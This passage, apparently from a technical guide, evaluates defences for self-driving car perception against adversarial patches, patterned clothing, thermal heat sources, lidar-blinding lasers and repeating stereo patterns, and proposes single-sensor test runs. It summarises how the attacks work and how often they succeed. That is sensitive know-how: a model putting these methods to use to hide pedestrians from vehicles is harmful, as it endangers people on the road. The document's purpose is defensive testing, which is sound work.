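Tests of patch-removal programs give some indirect support. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of them on a wider range of patches, then tested them on two kinds left out of the training. With SAC, the score rose from 34.3 to 64.5 against a T-shirt pattern and from 4.2 to 71.3 against another pattern. But with AD-YOLO, a program that learns to detect patches, the score against the second pattern rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. Training on varied patches can help with unfamiliar disguises, but checking whether it has requires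 a test on disguises that were not used in training.

Extra training data doesn't slow the detector down, but it can change how well the detector finds pedestrians who aren't disguised. Every new version therefore needs the old tests as well as the new ones.

### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Testing a defence with patches computed before it existed shows only whether it stops old patterns. An adaptive attack also tests whether it works against someone who has learned its design from a published paper or by taking a car apart.

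Two sets of results for the Faster R-CNN detector show how much difference it makes. Zheng and colleagues used patches made against the detector alone, whereas Li and colleagues used adaptive attacks:

| Defence | Patches made against the detector alone | Adaptive patch | Adaptive clothing (AdvTexture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
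| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| PBCAT | Not tested | 77.6 | 60.2 |

LGS is the clearest example. It added 34 points against the old patches, but under the adaptive attack the detector did worse with LGS than without it. The two studies used different patches and images, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the change in ranking is too large to dismiss, because the two best removal programs in the first test were the two worst in the second. None of the four gave useful protection against patterned clothing.

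Adaptive attacks also vary in strength. *Segment and Complete* reports that SAC holds up well under strong adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues bypassed SAC easily, but in the test by Li and colleagues it still added 20 points against patches. A supplier's own adaptive test is therefore not enough, and an outside team with time to improve its attack can judge the defence better.

PAD held up well when Zheng and colleagues attacked it, which they attribute to a complex internal model that makes an effective pattern hard to compute. A better method of computing patterns might remove that protection.

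An attacker doesn't always need to know which defence the car uses. *SpaNN* (2025) introduces another patch finder and tests it against patches designed to escape it. Although these patches weren't tuned against Jedi, they cut its ability to flag an attack well below the level Jedi's own paper had reported for adaptive attacks. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a similar result for real clothing. But the patches that escaped SpaNN were also less effective at hiding people, so a defence can be useful even if an attacker can get past it.

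### Which defence suits which disguise

A defence that works against one kind of disguise may do nothing for another:

| Disguise | Adversarial training | Patch removal | Certified detection | Ordinary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on the chest | Strong in digital tests | Good against known patches, weaker against adaptive ones | Guaranteed for about one object in ten | Not aimed at it |
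| Patterned outfit | Best results so far, but uneven | Almost none under adaptive attack | Usually too large to certify | Not aimed at it |
| Reflective workwear | Unknown | None, as there is no patch | None, as the strips are spread over the body | Most suitable, but little tested |
| Stroller or pushed bicycle | Unknown | None, as there is no patch | Only if the object fits within the certified size | Most suitable, but little tested |

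Of the defences against patterns, only the certified method could, in principle, also work against ordinary objects. Its proof holds for anything inside the patch area, whether a computed pattern or a small suitcase. In practice, a stroller close to the car is too large to fit within that area.

The table also shows why a supplier's claim that a detector "resists adversarial attacks" is little evidence that it is safe around road workers. A manufacturer with a limited budget should first defend against the disguises that it found to be both common and dangerous in its own tests. For most cars, these will be everyday objects and clothes.

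### A worked choice between four defences

Suppose a manufacturer wants to protect a Faster R-CNN detector against printed patches without missing more ordinary pedestrians. Li and colleagues give the scores it needs, all for the same photographs and with adaptive attacks:

| Defence | People without a patch | Change | People with a patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | – | 37.3 | – |
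| SAC | 96.2 | 0.0 | 57.1 | +19.8 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | −3.9 | 64.4 | +27.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | −0.1 | 47.0 | +9.7 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | −0.8 | 77.6 | +40.3 |

AP is not a count of missed people, but as a rough approximation, treat one point as one person in a hundred. Now suppose that the car passes 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 10 wear a patch:

| Defence | Extra people with a patch found | Extra people without a patch missed |
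|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 0 |
| Jedi | 3 | 390 |
| NAPGuard | 1 | 10 |
| PBCAT | 4 | 80 |

PBCAT gives the best protection against patches but would cause 20 times as many misses as it prevents. The two would be equal only if about 2% of pedestrians wore a patch. On these numbers, SAC is the better choice because it has no measured loss of ordinary accuracy and adds only 0.04 seconds per image.

The choice changes if the threat is patterned clothing. In the rendered scenes that Li and colleagues used for AdvTexture, a detector defended with SAC still missed almost all the wearers, and its score for plainly dressed people fell by 1.0 point. PBCAT raised the score by 60 points for wearers and 6.1 points for plainly dressed people. The manufacturer can't tell from these tests whether PBCAT would make its own detector better or worse at finding ordinary pedestrians.

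The manufacturer should therefore train a trial version with PBCAT and compare it with the current detector on its own road recordings, at the threshold the car uses, counting missed people instead of AP. If one pedestrian in 1,000 wears a patch and the retrained detector finds 4 more of these wearers in every 10,000 pedestrians, more than 4 extra misses among the other 9,990 would outweigh the gain. Four extra misses would raise the miss rate for that group by only 0.04 percentage points, so detecting the change would take recordings of far more than 10,000 people. A manufacturer that fears a deliberate attack on a particular person might accept more extra misses, but it should set the limit before it sees the results.

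## Adding lidar, radar and thermal cameras

A printed pattern fools a camera detector through colour and contrast, so a sensor that doesn't rely on these may still detect the person. Sensor fusion combines cameras with lidar, radar or thermal cameras partly for this reason. Whether it protects a disguised pedestrian depends on how the software handles conflicting sensor results.

### What each sensor measures about a person

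| Sensor | What it measures | Main weakness | Effect of a printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness of reflected light | No direct measure of distance | Can suppress the detection |
| Lidar | Distance to many points on a surface | Few points on distant people, worse in fog and rain | Little or none |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the car | Coarse outline, poor estimate of height | None |
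| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from warm surfaces | Needs a contrast in temperature | None, unless the garment also insulates |

Lidar times the return of a laser pulse. Light takes 133 nanoseconds to reach someone 20 metres away and come back, and a pattern printed on their shirt doesn't change that. The number of points that land on the person falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that fires every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically would put about 90 points on an adult at 20 metres, but only about 10 at 60 metres.

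A camera can make up for some of the missing lidar points. Drews, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFusion*, tested combinations of sensors on road recordings by the car-parts maker Bosch. Their lidar-only detector needed more than 17 points on a car to find it at least half the time, whereas a detector that also used the camera needed 8. They did not measure this for pedestrians.

Radar measures speed only along the line between the sensor and the object. Someone walking towards the car at 5 km/h moves at 1.4 metres per second along that line. Someone crossing the road at the same pace, at a point 7 degrees to one side of the car's heading, moves along it at only 0.17 metres per second, so speed barely distinguishes their body from a stationary object. Their swinging legs give a stronger speed signal.

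A pattern barely changes these measurements, because the wearer's shape, position and temperature stay the same. But some dyes reflect less of a lidar's laser light than others, and a thick printed jacket lets out less body heat than a thin plain one. The control garment should therefore have the same fabric and cut as the patterned one.

### The benefit for ordinary pedestrians

On the nuScenes benchmark, Ma and colleagues report an average precision on adults of about 50 with a camera alone and 86 to 89 with camera and lidar. Drews and colleagues list a score of 83.4 for the lidar-only CenterPoint detector, on the benchmark's broader "pedestrian" class.

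This benchmark counts a detection as correct only if its position on the road is accurate to within a set limit, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The camera's low score therefore does not mean that it missed half of the adults. In the Bosch recordings, a camera detector scored 1.1 on cars with the 0.5-metre limit and 27.6 with the 4-metre limit, so many of its errors were evidently in distance. These errors still matter, because a car uses distance to decide when to brake.

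DeepFusion reports scores on nuScenes pedestrians of 77.1 with lidar alone, 83.7 with lidar and camera, and 84.6 with radar as well. The camera added 6.6 points, but CenterPoint did almost as well with lidar alone, so a better lidar detector could have provided part of fusion's gain in 2022. Radar added only 0.9 points.

Extra sensors helped more in bad weather. On rainy days, the score for cars fell by an average of 7.1% with lidar alone, 4.0% with lidar and camera, and 2.7% with all three.

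Camera and radar together scored much lower than lidar alone. Averaged over the four distance limits, the score for cars was 12.0 with the camera, 21.5 with radar, 32.9 with both and 72.3 with lidar alone. Radar had particular trouble with stationary, partly hidden cars. If it has the same trouble with people, it would be a poor backup for detecting someone standing half behind a parked van.

### How one sensor can outvote another

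Early fusion combines the sensors' data before any objects are detected. Late fusion, which gave the best stroller scores, combines the bounding boxes from each sensor's detections. DeepFusion combines the data between these two stages. A separate network extracts features from each sensor's data, the software places the features on a shared overhead map and adds them together, and a final network looks for objects in the result.

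In an invented example of late fusion, the camera and lidar detectors each give a pedestrian a confidence score of 0.90. A patterned jacket then lowers the camera's score to 0.05. The threshold is 0.50, and the last column shows what happens if the camera is off instead:

| Rule for combining the scores | Camera deceived | Camera off |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the box if either sensor passes the threshold | Kept | Kept |
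| Keep it only if both pass | Dropped | Dropped |
| Average the scores available | 0.48, dropped | 0.90, kept |
| Multiply the odds, as for independent evidence | 0.32, dropped | 0.90, kept |

Under the last two rules, a camera that gives wrong results with high confidence does more harm than one that has failed, because the software can ignore a sensor it detects is off but has no basis for ignoring one that seems to work normally.

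With early fusion, the network learns how to combine the sensors from training data in which the camera is usually right. A strong enough camera signal that no person is there can then cancel what the lidar measured. TransFuser, which patterned clothing fooled in simulation, combines its sensors inside one network. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, James Tu and colleagues (2021) placed computer-designed objects on the roofs of cars to fool a camera-and-lidar detector. They traced the successful attacks mainly to the camera's features.

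The sensors may also depend on each other. For nuScenes, DeepFusion uses the lidar points to decide where on the map the camera's features belong. If someone deleted the lidar points on a pedestrian, much of the camera's evidence for that pedestrian would probably disappear too.

The first rule in the table, braking if either sensor detects a pedestrian, adds together the false alarms of both sensors. If the camera reports a phantom pedestrian once every 1,000 km and the lidar does so twice, the car brakes needlessly three times in that distance. In return, the car misses fewer pedestrians. If the camera misses 10% of them and the lidar 5%, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 0.5%. A jacket that raises the camera's miss rate to 75% raises the combined rate to 3.75%, which is far below 75% but 7.5 times the rate for plain clothes.

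### Disguises against thermal cameras

Thermal detectors identify people as warm, human-shaped areas, so a disguise has to change the pattern of heat. Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues did this in 2021 with a handheld board carrying small light bulbs. In filmed trials, the board cut the average precision of a YOLOv3 detector by 34%. A blank board of the same size cut it by 15%, so covering the body accounted for less than half of the effect.

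In 2022, the same group made clothing that insulated the wearer only in some places. In filmed tests, it cut average precision by 65%, compared with 28% when the insulation was arranged at random and 23% when it covered the whole garment. Ordinary winter clothes also hold in heat, so the 23% drop is a reason to include a heavy coat in any test of a thermal camera.

Because a visible-light camera might still detect someone in such clothing, Xingxing Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, looked for a patch whose outline affects both visible-light and thermal images. The patch succeeded against 73% of targets with YOLOv3 and 69% with Faster R-CNN. These tests used a separate detector for each camera rather than a system that combines their data.

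A heat source in the scene can also hide a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) describes three weaknesses in how thermal cameras process images, which can make a vehicle miss real obstacles or detect ones that aren't there. heise online's *Study* identifies the underlying study as *The Heat is On*. Its attacks needed no physical access to the camera.

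One weakness of a thermal camera is how it turns temperatures into shades of grey. In a simplified example, a scene ranges from 10 to 35 °C, and a pedestrian at 30 °C stands in front of a wall at 12 °C. If the camera spreads 256 shades evenly over that range, the person and the wall are about 184 shades apart. If an object at 200 °C is added, the same shades have to cover 190 degrees, which leaves only about 24 between the person and the wall, and the pedestrian fades into the background.

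*Not a Software Bug or Hack* (Parker, 2026) reports the study's figures for three thermal cameras, three detectors and two systems that fuse thermal and visible images. Heat sources cut average precision for pedestrians by up to 50%, and by up to 45% in the fused systems. In some tests at speeds up to 40 km/h, the systems missed the pedestrian every time. These are all worst cases, so they don't show how often a hot exhaust or a road-mending machine would hide someone. But the small difference between the two percentages suggests that the fused systems kept relying on the thermal image after the heat had spoiled it.

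The researchers also developed filters that detect and suppress misleading heat signals in real time. A manufacturer would have to test these with its own camera. Testers should also wait between runs, because some false images lasted for several minutes after the heat source had gone and could spoil the next run, including a control run.

### Shaped objects and lasers

A single object can mislead a camera and a lidar together if it has the right shape, because both sensors register shape. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2021) computed altered shapes for ordinary road objects such as traffic cones. The software that combines camera and lidar data in widely used driving systems failed to detect these objects more than 90% of the time. In simulation, a car running such software hit the object in every run.

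The attack hid the object itself, not a person. The attacker needed detailed knowledge of the fusion software and an object made accurately enough for its shape to work. Tu and colleagues had shown in 2020 that an object on a car's roof could hide the whole car from a lidar detector in 80% of cases. A pedestrian could in theory carry something similar, but a person has a different shape from a car and moves their limbs, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how well it would work.

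A laser can hide a person from lidar even if the person wears no disguise. The University of Florida (2022) announced that precisely timed laser light aimed at an approaching lidar could create a blind spot large enough to hide a moving pedestrian completely. The full paper, *You Can't See Me* (2023), reports that in tests with moving vehicles the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's lidar points with a success rate of 92.7%.

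This takes far more effort than putting on a shirt, because the attacker has to match the timing of the particular lidar and keep the laser on the car as it moves. A privacy seeker or prankster is therefore unlikely to try it. The camera still has a clear view of the pedestrian by day, so the attack is most dangerous at night, or when the software treats an empty patch of lidar data as proof that the road is clear. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on car perception, describes multi-sensor fusion as an emerging target.

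### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Some cars estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

With two cameras 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the point is on a fence whose stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost equally well, so the software may place the point 15 or 7.5 metres away instead.

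University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that this weakness affected several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving demonstration, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car appear so close that the vehicle behind braked needlessly. A pattern can also make an obstacle seem further away, which is the more dangerous error for a pedestrian. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the problem without an attacker.

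The same team changed the conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more examples. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement includes no success rates.

Stripes do not fool every system. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a pattern on a small patch had almost no effect, as the software judged a patch 7 metres away to be at 7.1 metres. Only a more carefully computed arrangement worked. The University of Florida team says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. These findings can both be right, since the result depends on the pattern and the software, but a tester should not assume that a striped shirt is a strong disguise.

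The evidence that a person can disappear from a stereo system's distance map comes from simulation. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a human model with a computed texture blended into the background of the map. The paper's tests with a complete driving system used a patterned vehicle rather than a person. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used real cameras, mounted 1.8 metres high and 0.3 metres apart on a small ground vehicle, and collected about 144 image pairs per test as the vehicle approached two patches. Without lidar to measure the true distance, the study calculated a substitute from the images. A tester with lidar or surveyed marks on the track can measure the distance error directly.

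### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla relies mainly on cameras for its self-driving software, while the robotaxi companies Waymo and Motional add lidar and radar. Both sides agree that cameras are essential but disagree about whether lidar and radar are worth their cost and the conflicts they create.

The argument for using only cameras starts from the fact that people drive with their eyes. TechRadar's *Waymos VD säger att självkörande system med enbart kameror inte räcker* reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts this and considers cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance, or for a system meant only to drive about as well as a person. Using only cameras also keeps the cost of a car down, which could put automatic braking into more cars. This might protect more pedestrians than a better system in far fewer cars.

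Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has gone further, arguing in 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. Resolving such disagreements is difficult. Duke University's *WARNING*, about a study of attacks on lidar, quotes the study's lead author, Spencer Hallyburton. He considered stereo cameras a promising check on lidar, but said nobody had sufficiently validated software for judging whether the two agree or for deciding what to do if they don't. The later findings on striped patterns make the problem harder, because the stereo cameras may be wrong when the two disagree.

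Removing the second sensor hides the disagreement without solving the problem. If a patterned jacket fools the camera, a camera-only car has no conflicting reading to show that anything is wrong. A car with lidar at least has evidence it could act on, for example by slowing down until the sensors agree.

Dolgov argues that the safety of a camera-only system stops improving before it is good enough for a driverless car, because darkness, dust or a blocked lens can disable cameras within seconds. He gives the example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in the wipers and blocked a camera. Ram Machness, chief executive of the radar maker Arbe, argues in Motor1's *Tesla a supprimé le radar, mais certains veulent le rétablir* that AI can interpret an image better but can't recover information that the camera never recorded. Neither company is neutral, since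 Arbe sells radar and Waymo has invested heavily in several sensors.

Machness's argument also fits some disguises better than others. A person in black on an unlit road may leave too little trace in the image for any software to find, but better software could in principle detect a person in a patterned shirt, who is plainly visible in the image.

Fleet crash records don't show whether extra sensors protect against these disguises. Motional's cars have driven more than two million miles without an at-fault crash, according to TechRadar. At 95% confidence, that rules out only rates above about 1.5 such crashes per million miles, and probably few of the pedestrians on those roads wore anything designed to fool a detector. TechRadar also repeats a claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash three times as often as human drivers, but differences in roads, software and reporting could explain part of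 any such gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

ADAC's night test is a better guide to disguises. Reflective workwear defeated cars both with and without radar. One possible reason is that radar also picks up signs and parked cars, so the software waits for the camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking hard for a radar echo. The test can't show whether lidar would have helped.

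This evidence supports adding lidar to driverless cars, because clothing affects it less than the other sensors and it locates people accurately. The case for adding radar alone is weaker. In either design, the number of sensors matters less than whether another sensor can trigger the brakes when the camera detects nothing.

### Testing one sensor at a time

A tester can find this out by disabling or deceiving one sensor at a time while everything else stays the same, and recording whether the car still brakes:

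| Run | Change | What it means if the car fails to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None, plain clothes | The other runs can't measure a further loss |
| Camera off | Cover the lens or cut the signal | The other sensors can't stop the car by themselves |
| Camera deceived | Clothing already shown to defeat this camera detector | The camera can outvote the other sensors |
| Lidar off | Cut the signal | Camera and radar aren't enough |
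| Lidar deceived | Delete the person's points from recorded data | The software trusts an empty space in the lidar data |
| Radar off | Cut the signal | The car needs radar to confirm a pedestrian |
| Thermal camera deceived | A hot object near the person | Heat can hide the person from the whole system |
| Stereo cameras deceived | A striped fence behind the person | A wrong distance can delay braking |

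The two camera runs are the most useful to compare. If the car brakes when the camera is covered but not when clothing hides the pedestrian from it, the other sensors work and the fault is in how the software combines the sensors' data. Changing the rule for combining them could help, but adding another sensor might not.

Some cars won't drive themselves with a sensor off. That is a safe response, but the tester should log it separately from braking, because it doesn't show what the car does when a sensor gives wrong data but appears to be working. If the car won't drive itself, the tester can record a normal approach, remove one sensor's data and replay the rest through the software. The replay shows whether and when the software commands braking, but not whether the car stops in time, so the tester should repeat the worst cases on a track.

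The tester should also note the distance at which the car began braking, since a car that still stops without lidar may do so with much less room to spare. The most important single-sensor runs are worth repeating at night and in rain, when several sensors get worse at once and the backup may fail along with the camera.

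## Checks that do not depend on recognising a person

A second sensor protects a disguised pedestrian only if the software will brake for an object it can't classify. If lidar detects a solid object 20 metres ahead but the planner accepts only labelled objects, the detection has no effect on the car's path or speed. Some checks make the car respond to any solid object in its path. Others compare an object's label with how it moves or looks, and raise an alarm if the two don't match.

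### Braking for anything solid

An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cells and gives each one a probability that something solid fills it. Lidar can fill in the map directly. When a laser pulse returns from 20 metres away, the cells it passed through are probably empty, the cell at 20 metres is probably occupied, and the cells behind it are unknown. The software combines successive measurements by multiplying the odds:

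new odds = old odds × P(measurement if occupied) ÷ P(measurement if empty)

If a cell starts at even odds of being occupied, and a laser return is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, three returns raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. The calculation does not depend on what the object is. The software also has to let old evidence fade, or a person crossing the road would leave a trail of cells marked as occupied.

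This version needs calibration but no labelled pedestrians. A camera version needs training because a neural network has to estimate from the image which cells are full. The network usually learns from lidar recordings of the same scenes, so nobody has to label the objects. But it still relies on appearance, so an unfamiliar texture or a computed pattern could mislead it.

Free-space estimation marks the road surface the car can drive on, and the planner treats everything else as blocked. A network learns to do this from images in which people or lidar have outlined that surface. Roads vary less than the things that stand on them, so the network has less to learn, but it can mistake anything that looks like road for drivable surface.

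The simplest general obstacle detectors fit a surface to the lidar points on the road and group the points that rise above it. They need no training, but someone has to choose a minimum height. A minimum of 15 centimetres would catch a person lying in the road, but also some kerbs. Another option is to train an ordinary detector on a single class called "object". This could work well for strollers, which lidar detectors often seem to find but mislabel.

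### Why this suits strollers, and what it leaves unsolved

An occupancy map records which cells of the space around the car are filled, so it does not need the training images of people with strollers, shopping trolleys and other objects needed to improve a pedestrian detector. A man behind a stroller fills cells in the car's path whether the detector labels the pair a pedestrian, a bicycle or nothing at all, and the car has to stop in every case.

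A car that reacts only to occupied cells in its path can react too late to someone about to enter it. Suppose a man is 2 metres to the side of the path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, while the car is 30 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. The car reacts when he enters the path 1.4 seconds later, with 10 metres left. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs almost 14 metres to stop, so it hits him at about 26 km/h.

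Comparing successive maps would help, because the occupied cells are moving sideways and the software can predict where they will go next. This doesn't work for someone standing at the kerb, because without a label the software can't distinguish a person who may step out from a litter bin.

The software in the Uber car in Tempe had a category for unknown objects, which it treated as stationary. According to the NTSB report, it did not treat such an object as a possible obstacle unless the object was directly in the car's path. When the woman was partly in the lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds, that plan had become impossible.

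A label-free check is therefore best as a backup in the last few seconds before a possible collision, while the car still uses labels to anticipate who might enter the road.

### Simulated elephants and picture walls

Driving software that learns from examples doesn't necessarily learn to stop for solid objects in general. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz tested this in the CARLA simulator in April 2026. They built 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a familiar scenario and the other an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants* (Prada, 2026) describes an elephant crossing the street and a playground slide blocking traffic.

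Seven learned driving models drove every route three times. The table gives success rates for the four that did best on the familiar routes, and for a rule-based program that the researchers wrote to handle the new scenarios:

| Program | Information it receives | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
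| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | Exact data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The last row shows that a car could complete nearly all of the unfamiliar routes. Across the seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8% in relative terms. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, explains that the relative figure is calculated by dividing the loss by the original score.

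The four best models' combined score for success and driving quality fell by only 7.2% on average in scenarios that replaced pedestrians with animals, or altered stop signs and the vehicles ahead. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes drew its pedestrian box around an animal's legs, so the car often stopped because it had misclassified the animal as a person. This reliance on visible legs would fail for someone whose legs are behind a stroller.

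The models did far worse with walls across the road. All four had a combined score of 0, down from about 100 on the matching familiar routes. In four of the five cases, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road, and several models planned to drive into it. But a score of 0 means they also failed in the fifth case, so the pictures can't be the whole explanation. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which a picture doesn't fool, and it still did not respond properly to the wall.

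Detecting an obstacle is evidently not enough if the planner has learned to respond only to certain kinds. PlanT 2.0 received every object's position from the simulator, yet its score fell by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. In another scenario, it had learned to rely on traffic cones to avoid roadworks, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign.

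When a small group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs. Its output often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The study tested research models in a simulator with only partly realistic images, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 kinds of scenario, so each kind has only about six. The results give manufacturers good reason to add a separate obstacle check, outside the learned planner and with its own access to the brakes, instead of assuming that the planner has learned to make this check. However, the study doesn't measure how well a separate check would work.

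### Comparing the label with the motion

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, introduced a check called PercepGuard in 2023. It leaves the detector and tracker as they are and examines their output in four steps:

1. The tracker supplies the object's boxes from successive frames, each described by its position, width and height.
2. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, updates that summary with each new box.
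3. From the summary alone, without seeing the image, the network estimates what kind of object moves like this.
4. If its answer differs from the detector's label, the software raises an alarm.

For example, a car directly ahead stays near the middle of the image in a wide box, while a pedestrian on the pavement has a tall, narrow box that drifts towards the edge. The network needs about five frames, which the paper says is 0.17 seconds for a camera taking 30 frames a second. But the test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. A tester should check whether five frames are still enough at the car's own frame rate.

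Most of the tests used patterns that made a detector label a car as a person. These are the shares of successful attacks that PercepGuard flagged:

| Attack | Images | Motion only | With speed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch made without knowledge of the check | Real video, altered digitally | Over 99% | – |
| Adaptive patch, largest size | Real video, altered digitally | 86% | – |
| Adaptive patch, largest size | Simulated | – | 99% |
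| Same, with the car's speed sensor also falsified | Simulated | – | 85% |
| Same, with speed sensor and lidar falsified | Simulated | – | 73% |
| Adaptive pattern projected over most of the scene | Real video, altered digitally | 42% | – |
| Adaptive pattern projected over most of the scene | Simulated | – | 97% |

The speed data consist of the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. They make the check harder to evade because a real pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at 60 km/h. But the results with and without speed data come from different sets of images, so the speed data may not explain the whole improvement.

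In trials with a monitor or projector on real vehicles, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of objects in real video and 8% in simulation. When Man and colleagues trained it in simulation and ran it on real video, the rate was 17%. The real videos came from a collection with about 130,000 objects in 18 hours of driving, so a 5% rate would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds. A car can't brake for each of them, and the researchers recommend using the check only to warn the planner of an anomaly.

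Tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 altered sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 would mean that it caught every attack without a false alarm. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, found that it flagged 96% of attacks but also 23% of correctly labelled objects. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because the attacks worked only in some frames, as an imperfect disguise would. These gaps made a person seem to jump from one place to the next, so the network inferred a vehicle's speed.

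Mistaking a person for a car is the error that endangers pedestrians, but PercepGuard's main tests measured the reverse, cars mistaken for people. PercepGuard also needs the detector's bounding boxes. Man and colleagues state that it can't help with an object the detector never found, and suggest lidar for that case.

### Adding size, texture and surroundings

PhySense, the check that Yu and colleagues propose, uses more kinds of evidence. It estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image, then compares the object's size with the sizes typical of each class. It also samples eight small areas of the object's surface to tell cloth from metal. A neural network identifies behaviour such as turning. A set of rules detects interactions, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist, because a driver's reaction to an object is evidence about what it is. Finally, the software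 chooses the combination of labels that best fits all the objects in the scene.

The size comparison uses Bayes' rule, and an invented example shows how it could go wrong for a stroller. Suppose that 30% of objects are pedestrians, 10% bicycles and 60% cars. An object 1.6 metres long matches 1% of pedestrians, 50% of bicycles and 1% of cars. The probability that it is a bicycle is then:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.01) = 85%

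If the box encloses both a person and their stroller, its size suggests a bicycle, and PhySense would have to use texture and behaviour to correct the error. Without size evidence, the share of wrong labels that PhySense corrected fell from 98% to 70%, a larger drop than from removing any other kind of evidence.

On two driving datasets and a simulated one, PhySense flagged more than 99% of wrong labels and suggested the right label for at least 98%. It raised false alarms for 0% to 5% of objects. The paper also lists false-negative rates of up to 5.6%, which are hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 99%. Many of the errors were mix-ups between cars and trucks, which hardly matter for braking. The check took 0.037 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre.

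Yu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on PhySense. One used patterns designed to disturb the texture and behaviour evidence, and 12% of these patterns got past PhySense at least once. Patterns tuned on its final output did so 7% of the time, and the third method never succeeded. The search for these patterns was slow, and the researchers accept that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better. They also collected 8.6 hours of real driving video with a Tesla Model 3, but the patterns in those trials were on vehicles, so the results are weak evidence about clothing.

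*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) compares an object's visible parts with its label, and reports that adaptive attacks had to be 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on trackers. This check could work against a patterned shirt that leaves the head and legs in view, provided that the detector still draws a box around the wearer. *AD²* (2026) trains a network to look for disagreement between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. A shirt probably looks much the same to two cameras on the same car, so comparing frames seems more promising for pedestrians.

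### Keeping the history when the label changes

Uber's change after Tempe is much simpler than either of these systems. The tracker stores an object's past positions separately from its label, and a new label changes only the assumptions about where the object might go next. Uber's change needs no training and raises no alarms.

In an invented example, the software needs 0.3 seconds of positions to estimate an object's speed, and the object's label changes every 0.5 seconds. If the software erases past positions at each change, it has a speed estimate for only 0.2 of every 0.5 seconds, or 40% of the time. If it keeps them, it always has an estimate after the first 0.3 seconds.

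Tracking an object for longer also gives a better estimate of its speed. If each position is off by about 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two positions 0.3 seconds apart is typically off by 0.5 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. If the positions are 1.5 seconds apart, the error falls to 0.1 metres per second.

Keeping a track's history can also preserve a mistake. If a person steps out from behind a parked van and the tracker assigns their box to the van's track, the software treats the van's history of standing still as the person's. It should compare the old track with the new positions and start a new track if they don't match. Testers can check both cases by replaying a recorded crossing with the labels changed by hand. The predicted path should hardly move when only the label changes.

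### The cost of needless braking

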